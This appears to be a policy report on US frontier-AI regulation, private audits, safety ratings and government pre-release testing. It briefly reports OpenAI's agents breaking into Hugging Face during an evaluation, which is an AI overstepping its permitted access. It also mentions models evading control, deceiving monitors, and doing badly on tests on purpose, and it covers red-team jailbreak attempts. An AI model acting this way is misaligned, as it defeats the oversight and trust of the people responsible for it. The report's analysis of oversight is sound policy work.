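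The bill is weakest when a developer disagrees with the IVO. It describes corrective actions as "recommended", so a developer that replied on time, declined the advice and kept selling its model would not clearly have broken the law. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap. But the bill's list of punishable violations doesn't mention those rules, so a developer could challenge a fine for breaking them.

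A developer that failed to hire an IVO, denied it access or misled the Under Secretary would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that went without an IVO for a year could owe $365 million. That is far more than it could owe under the Illinois act, but less than two days of revenue at Anthropic's October run rate. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the system, could also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

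The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An IVO that found an imminent danger of this kind would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

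The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would last up to 45 days. Developers would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this in an emergency. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Courts could review a final order, but before then they could hear only constitutional challenges. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could face up to ten years in prison. The orders would normally also apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs.

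Only the Secretary would hold these strong powers. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. The bill also makes these powers the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit protects developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary refused to act, no other official could act on that ground.

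### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Everything the IVO does depends on what counts as acceptable. Under the bill, a developer has done enough if its model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how probable and how large each is. One natural way to write this is

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm if it happens.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, but there is a 1% chance that someone will use it in an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the attack would cause $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. The model would pass easily despite an expected death toll of 1,000.

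Suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of the attack. It would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, 50 times its cost. The bill's definition doesn't require it, because the model already passes without it. Courts in negligence cases often consider whether a further precaution would have been worth its cost, and by that test, omitting this safeguard would be indefensible.

The result also depends on the probability of an attack, which nobody can measure well. In this example the model fails if that probability exceeds 5%. A cautious IVO might estimate 6% and a relaxed one 1%, and neither could prove the other wrong. Developers would soon learn which IVOs produce low estimates.

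The definition also leaves unclear which benefits count. It doesn't exclude the developer's profits, or benefits that customers could have got from a rival's model. A popular product would justify more risk than an unpopular one with the same dangers, which favors the companies that already dominate the market. Most of the people who might die in an attack would have had no say in whether the benefits justified the risk.

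Still, there is a reasonable case for weighing benefits. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably block every frontier model, including ones that could help develop vaccines or find security flaws before criminals do. A fixed numerical limit would avoid counting benefits, but IVOs would still have to estimate the same uncertain probability. Illinois has no criterion at all. Congress could improve the definition by requiring developers to take every precaution worth its cost, as well as to show that total benefits outweigh total risk. The Under Secretary might be able to achieve some of this through the minimum requirements for frameworks.

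### Why 10^26 operations may be the wrong threshold

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that Anthropic's figures include later stages of training. The bill also counts those stages, so using its counting method wouldn't put the models above the threshold.

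The bill would probably still cover Anthropic. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and a commenter on the same post points out that Anthropic's statement does not rule out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed the threshold. Anthropic's revenue and spending would then almost certainly put it in the top tier. But the bill requires frameworks and release reports only for models above the threshold, and the Secretary could suspend only those models and some of their descendants. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would therefore fall outside these rules. A rival that trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under the bill, however capable the models were.

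The problem is likely to get worse. If developers need g times less computation each year to reach the same capability, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need

10^26 ÷ g^t

in t years. With a threefold improvement each year, that is about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The commenter guesses that new methods in 2026 did provide a gain of about threefold, and that Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26, and one more improvement would take it below the threshold.

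The Under Secretary couldn't respond by lowering the threshold, because the bill allows only increases. This is odd because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The restriction protects small companies from an official who wants to expand the rules, but it also means Congress would have to pass another law each time the threshold became too high. King identified this weakness before Anthropic's disclosure and wanted the Under Secretary to be able to move the threshold in either direction.

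Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, as 凤凰网 also reports. McCandlish thinks the change may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, although a lower threshold would also cover some of Anthropic's smaller competitors.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the 10^25 threshold for that reason. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reprints his view that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 he put leading models at around 10^27 operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed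 that his estimate was far too high for most of its own models.

Sacks is right that computation gets cheaper, so more companies will cross any fixed computing threshold. But the FRONTIER Act's other tests largely resolve this problem. A startup that crossed the 10^25 threshold without spending $1 billion would only have to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents. Congress could lower the computing threshold and still reserve the expensive duties for companies that can afford them.

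King suggests that the rules should also cover any model that scores high enough on at least one of several capability tests chosen by the Commerce Department. This would catch efficient models, but developers wouldn't know until after training whether the rules applied, and they would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers use it, with other measurements, to set common limits on their own progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn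 to write code and solve science problems, so a limit based on loss alone could miss dangerous skills that a model acquires in that stage.

### The Great American AI Act and state laws

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger proposal. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. The FRONTIER Act leaves out CAISI, the government's AI testing center. According to King, the draft included CAISI in the system for overseeing IVOs and authorized $100 million a year for it.

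Most of the opposition was to the draft's federal preemption, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

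The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. They could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and pass general laws that don't single out AI developers. New York City's audit requirement for hiring software would probably survive, because it applies to employers and concerns bias.

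It is unclear whether the bill would override the Illinois audit law. King describes the bill as overriding new state laws, which suggests that Illinois could keep its audits. But the text forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, and a developer could argue that "new" means any duty the federal act doesn't impose. The answer matters most for companies that Illinois covers but the federal bill regulates lightly. Congress could settle the question by naming the state laws it wants to keep.

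Preemption also makes the computing threshold more important. The ban on new state rules about incident reporting covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control, federal law wouldn't require a report, and a state couldn't pass a new law aimed at AI developers to require one. The ban on state audits may be narrower, because it applies to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines in terms of frontier models.

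The argument for preemption is still serious. Companies that sell nationally would otherwise have to satisfy several audit laws with different deadlines and definitions, and preparing similar reports for each state takes time away from safety work. In exchange for preemption, the bill would let state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. A compromise would be to override state rules only for the developers and models that the federal system covers.

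### The leaked Anthropic bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its computing threshold of 10^25 was stricter than the FRONTIER Act's, but the bill was weaker in other respects. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that evaluators would need no license and that the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block a model first and defend the decision later. Waiting a few weeks for a court could matter a great deal if a model was already helping an attacker.

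News coverage focused on how much harm would justify blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so it differs from Anthropic's proposal on other points.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had turned proposals it had been making for months into legislative language because policymakers wanted to see how they would look. He added that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. This criticism seems fair, because legislators often start from the text they are given, and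 a weak draft from a company known for its concern about safety could lower what everyone else asks for. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act won over some people who had disliked the earlier draft. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the draft "net-negative as written" but the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called it "meaningfully better". The sponsors argue that it would replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

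Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, also welcomed the bill and looks forward to a competitive market of verifiers. It may have an interest in that market as a would-be certifier. King expects competition to improve IVOs' work, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might also prefer an IVO that is easy to satisfy, an objection California's Senate committee raised to SB 813. The Under Secretary would have to guard against IVOs competing in this way.

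The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act seems to have made little visible progress since. If it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

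## Private audits, certificates and ratings of AI developers

In 2026, private bodies were auditing AI developers, publishing grades and selling certificates, none of which requires a new law. They influence developers through contracts, publicity and insurance. They can't order a company to withdraw a model or open its records, so their findings depend heavily on what the company agrees to show them.

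### What an auditor would verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for private audits of frontier developers. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by an AI system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out the social harms.

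Audits like this hardly existed when the paper came out. The few evaluators with more access than ordinary customers usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could strongly influence what the evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they published.

The central recommendation is to audit the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. Suppose auditors correctly conclude that the filters on a developer's public chatbot block dangerous requests. The developer's engineers might still be using a version with no filters and much wider permissions, or someone could steal the model and run it without the filters. The finding could also be out of date within weeks if the developer connects the chatbot to a new tool or relaxes a filter. Auditors would therefore also look at how the company protects its models and uses its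 computing hardware, and who makes its safety decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are rough:

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an external interface, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and actual practice; any concealment |
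| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Negligence; test results that the company selected because they looked good | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
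| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. For example, an auditor would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use, which would catch a substitution like PIP's.

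AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company is cheating, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an AI safety agreement. In January, the researchers thought AAL-4 might be feasible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to have done one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

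Given their revenues, the leading companies could easily afford any of these audits. The harder problems are finding enough qualified auditors and protecting trade secrets during the audits.

### An inspector for AI auditors

A developer who wants an easy audit could look for an undemanding auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, the US board that inspects accounting firms. It would set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations. It could inspect an audit by having a different auditor repeat the work with the same access.

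A government would give final approval to the body's standards. To keep any one government from controlling the body, several could have the power to appoint and remove its board members. The board would include many people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and the body's funding would come from a range of sources. The paper doesn't specify a levy like the PCAOB's support fee.

This body would have to get most of its power from legislation. An accounting firm that loses its PCAOB registration can't legally audit listed companies, whereas an AI auditor expelled from a private scheme could keep working for any client willing to hire it. Customers and insurers could insist on accredited auditors, but a developer with a popular model might be able to refuse.

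In the meantime, the researchers want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of audit quality. One measure would be whether two auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions. This would be a useful place to start, because an inspector can't fairly punish an auditor for disagreeing with a repeat audit if competent auditors often disagree. Several of the researchers work for organizations that could benefit from a larger audit market, including METR, the SB 813 sponsor Fathom, and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate.

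### The AI Safety Index: grades for companies

Most customers will never commission an audit. A hospital that wants an AI agent to answer patients' calls, for example, is more likely to look for a grade or certificate. It might find a grade for the company that developed the underlying model, a benchmark result for the model and a certificate for the agent, each based on an assessment of different things.

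The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts in AI and its governance reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from current harms to whistleblower protection. The evidence came from public sources and from a survey that companies could choose to answer. The reviewers graded each area, using their own judgment about how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results:

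| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Small differences between letter grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a third of a letter higher in every area, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much too large for such a change to explain.

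No company scored above D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

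The graded companies don't pay for the Index, and the reviewers volunteered their time, so it avoids the conflict of interest in credit ratings. But it has a different conflict, because the Future of Life Institute, which publishes it, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and low grades help make the case for regulation. That doesn't show that the grades are wrong, but the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one was unusually harsh.

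The detail behind the grade is probably the most useful part for the hospital. The Future of Life Institute recommends, for example, that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. That is worth knowing before signing a long contract. The grade doesn't show whether a particular model gives callers dangerous advice, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the scores as certifications of how models perform in use. A company can also improve its grade by publishing more, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing.

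### AILuminate: grades for chat systems

MLCommons tests AI systems directly with its AILuminate benchmark, which sends a chat system 12,000 private prompts covering 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and bad medical advice. Another 12,000 prompts are public so that developers can practice. A set of AI models judges whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules.

The grade depends on how often a system breaks the rules compared with a reference, which combines the two best-performing small models whose weights anyone can download. Suppose the reference gives 240 bad responses to the 12,000 prompts, or 2%. The grades would then be:

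- Poor: more than 720 bad responses
- Fair: more than 360
- Good: 120 to 360
- Very Good: fewer than 120
- Excellent: fewer than 12, whatever the reference does

A "Good" rating means a system is about as safe as the better small models available at the time. If those models improve and MLCommons updates the reference, a system could drop from "Good" to "Fair" without changing.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems under version 1.0. Four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was rated Excellent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the same grade as Gemma 2 9b, a far smaller and less capable model, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much damage a system could do. Two Mistral models were rated Fair by themselves but Good with a filter on their output. A hospital that bought one of these models without the filter would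 get a less safe system than the one that earned the higher grade.

These results are for models from 2024, so they are little help to someone choosing a model in late 2026. The benchmark also tests only single exchanges, so it wouldn't show whether an agent becomes less careful over a long call with a distressed patient or books the wrong appointment. MLCommons has published a draft test of how much safety declines when users try to get around a system's restrictions, but the results it released don't name the models. It is also working on a standard for the reliability of AI agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

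MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium whose member companies pay dues. Its members include Google and Microsoft, which made some of the models it graded. Its private prompts and published scoring rules leave less room for favoritism than an expert's judgment would, but members still have some influence over which hazards its benchmark covers.

### AIUC-1: certificates linked to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, certifies individual AI agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements on subjects such as security, reliability and privacy. According to Schellman, an audit firm in the scheme, a vendor first works with AIUC to fix any gaps. AIUC then simulates misuse of the agent and checks for errors such as invented facts.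 Schellman or another approved firm examines the vendor's policies and records, and AIUC issues the certificate. The audit is annual, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

Companies have started to use the certificate in their marketing. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its AI platforms had earned it after more than 900 technical tests. On November 18, BlackLine said it was the first company with an agent-based platform for financial operations to be certified (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These announcements show that vendors value the certificate, but not how many applicants failed or whether certified agents cause fewer problems.

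A vendor seeking AIUC-1 certification pays for it, chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the accompanying insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps clients prepare for the tests it runs. California's AB 1405 will forbid registered auditors from assessing their own work in this way in the audits it covers.

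AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes harm. This is an advantage over a rating agency, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC would earn $200,000 from a client with a weak product, and that certifying it adds a 1% chance of a $50 million claim. If AIUC bears the whole claim, its expected cost is $500,000, so it should refuse. If other insurers cover 90%, AIUC's expected cost falls to $50,000 and certifying the product becomes profitable. Other insurers do seem to be involved. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* quotes ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, as saying that certification had allowed "leading insurers" to cover it.

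An insurer also has no direct financial stake in damage beyond the limit of its cover. AIUC has offered cover of up to $50 million, according to the newsletter Why You Should Join, while the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns that many agents run on a few companies' models, so a single flaw could produce claims from many customers at once. According to the report, insurers could still offer billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

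The certificate would give the hospital some evidence that someone had tested an agent's security, but vendors can meet some of the requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the certificate covers, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also suggests looking for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how the vendor manages its AI work.

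In October, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, partnered with AIUC on a certification for business risks from AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on the security of software companies. The partnership could make AIUC's scheme more independent, but only if the AICPA has some control over the standard or the auditors.

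### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI brought in METR while its own investigation was still under way. It did so voluntarily, so the case is a good test of how much outside scrutiny a developer will accept after a serious failure.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, four more than planned. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning, which was far more than an evaluator could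 see from outside.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events from June 26 to July 13. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could therefore study what happened in the main incident, but not whether OpenAI had responded well.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It needed them because three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in the time available. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Stan points out that the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. Related models could share blind spots, which would make some errors harder to catch. The free usage was worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues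 expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. An investigator without that budget would have to accept help from the company or read much less of the evidence.

METR could publish the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made corrections and changed emphasis and tone.

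METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers. It worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. Refusing a fee therefore didn't make METR fully independent, because it still relied on OpenAI for access.

After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behavior. The Decoder reports that a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access, though a shorter inquiry could establish the basic facts. METR's August investigation was closer to the shorter inquiry.

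### Benchmarks that stop being informative

Critics of certificates and grades point out that AI benchmarks often become saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets top marks and the results no longer help anyone choose between them. Developers can also train a model to do well on a familiar benchmark without making it safer in general.

Keeping the prompts private, as AILuminate does, makes this kind of cheating harder. Brundage and colleagues also propose that developers promise not to store auditors' tests or train on them. Auditors could plant distinctive text in the tests and later check whether a model had learned it. They would choose their own methods and leave time for unscripted attempts to find weaknesses. However, results become harder to compare when every auditor uses different tests.

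A saturated test is still informative when it measures a dangerous ability. If every new model gets full marks on a test of hacking skill, the test can't rank them, but it shows that they all have the skill. Auditors would then have to find out whether the safeguards work, which requires deeper access than running a benchmark does.

### Models that change after certification

A certificate describes a system as it was on the day someone tested it. Similarly, the Index used evidence only up to June 3, so OpenAI's lead in risk assessment doesn't reflect the Hugging Face incident in July.

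Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and an important change would suspend or downgrade it until someone reviewed the system. Automated monitoring would watch for changes that the developer didn't report. Aviation and information security already have versions of this rule, but AI systems change much more often, and there is no agreement on which changes are important enough to affect a certificate. A rule strict enough to catch gradual changes could leave a certificate permanently suspended.

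AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a simpler compromise. If the hospital's vendor replaced the underlying model at a random time, the next test would come about six weeks later on average, and three months later at most. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that books appointments. If the agent advises patients about medicines, the hospital should probably require the vendor to repeat the tests on any new model before switching to it.

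### Auditors who might work for the developers

Many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or might want a job there. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors, but audits would be hard to trust if these people could work on them without restrictions.

Brundage and colleagues suggest different rules for different roles on an audit team. A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited company, while other team members would have to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. The researchers also want to train academics as auditors, because they often have the technical skills and might welcome the extra income. These measures would help, but the hope of a job offer could still influence an auditor.

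Audit firms have a similar problem with their income. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. To stay under 15%, an AI audit firm would need at least seven clients, even if they all paid equal fees. The Index grades only nine companies, three of them Chinese, so hardly any firm could meet this limit by auditing frontier developers alone. A firm could instead take on other work or accept a higher limit. Brundage and colleagues would prefer that auditors not depend on their clients' money, and called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay them.

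## Government testing and licensing before release

Private auditors can examine a frontier developer only on terms that the developer accepts. A government could insist on access, and it has classified threat information that most private auditors never see. The United States and Britain each have a unit that tests frontier models before release, but developers take part voluntarily and the testers can't stop a release. When the US government forced a model off the market in June 2026, it used export controls.

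### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

The American unit is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though proposals for its future mostly use the name CAISI. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Neither unit has a statute of its own, so the government in office can redirect or close it fairly easily.

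Both units depend on voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American unit, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI reached further agreements with developers in May 2026. Neither unit can demand access to a model, delay its release, order fixes or impose fines.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, gives $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than a twentieth of the PCAOB's budget, and it would pay for only a few of the high-assurance (AAL-3) audits that Brundage and colleagues describe.

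The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. ABC News reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and that Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting there could bring CAISI more money and influence, but while its reports stay private, outsiders couldn't tell if someone had softened a finding to please the president or the industry.

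### What a pre-release test involves

In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint report on OpenAI's o1, a much weaker model than the current ones. OpenAI gave them access before release, and they tested its abilities in cyberattacks, biology and software development. The American team gave o1 a set of 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the other models the team tried. It also solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could.

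The two governments' tests showed that o1 was somewhat better at hacking than earlier models. OpenAI couldn't conclude from them that o1 was safe to release, because neither government had set a score above which a model would be too dangerous. The testers also had limited time, and a model may do better with different prompts or tools, so such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out.

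Testers also try to bypass a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total doing this before Claude Fable 5 launched. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually and thought it impossible to prevent all narrower jailbreaks.

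### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on May 21 but canceled the event because he feared the order would slow American companies. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that David Sacks had raised concerns. The rejected draft allowed up to 90 days of testing, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days on June 2.

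The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies measure this with classified benchmarks.
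2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government could have more time before the public release. The order doesn't specify what happens if a model does badly in the tests, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. CAISI has only a minor role, since the order mentions NIST's director as someone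 to consult.

These benchmarks, like the capability tests that King suggests for the FRONTIER Act, could cover efficiently trained models, but a developer might not know until late in training whether its model qualified.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction but thought it gave the NSA director too much discretion. He warned that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract (Newsday, 2026).

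### The dispute over secrecy

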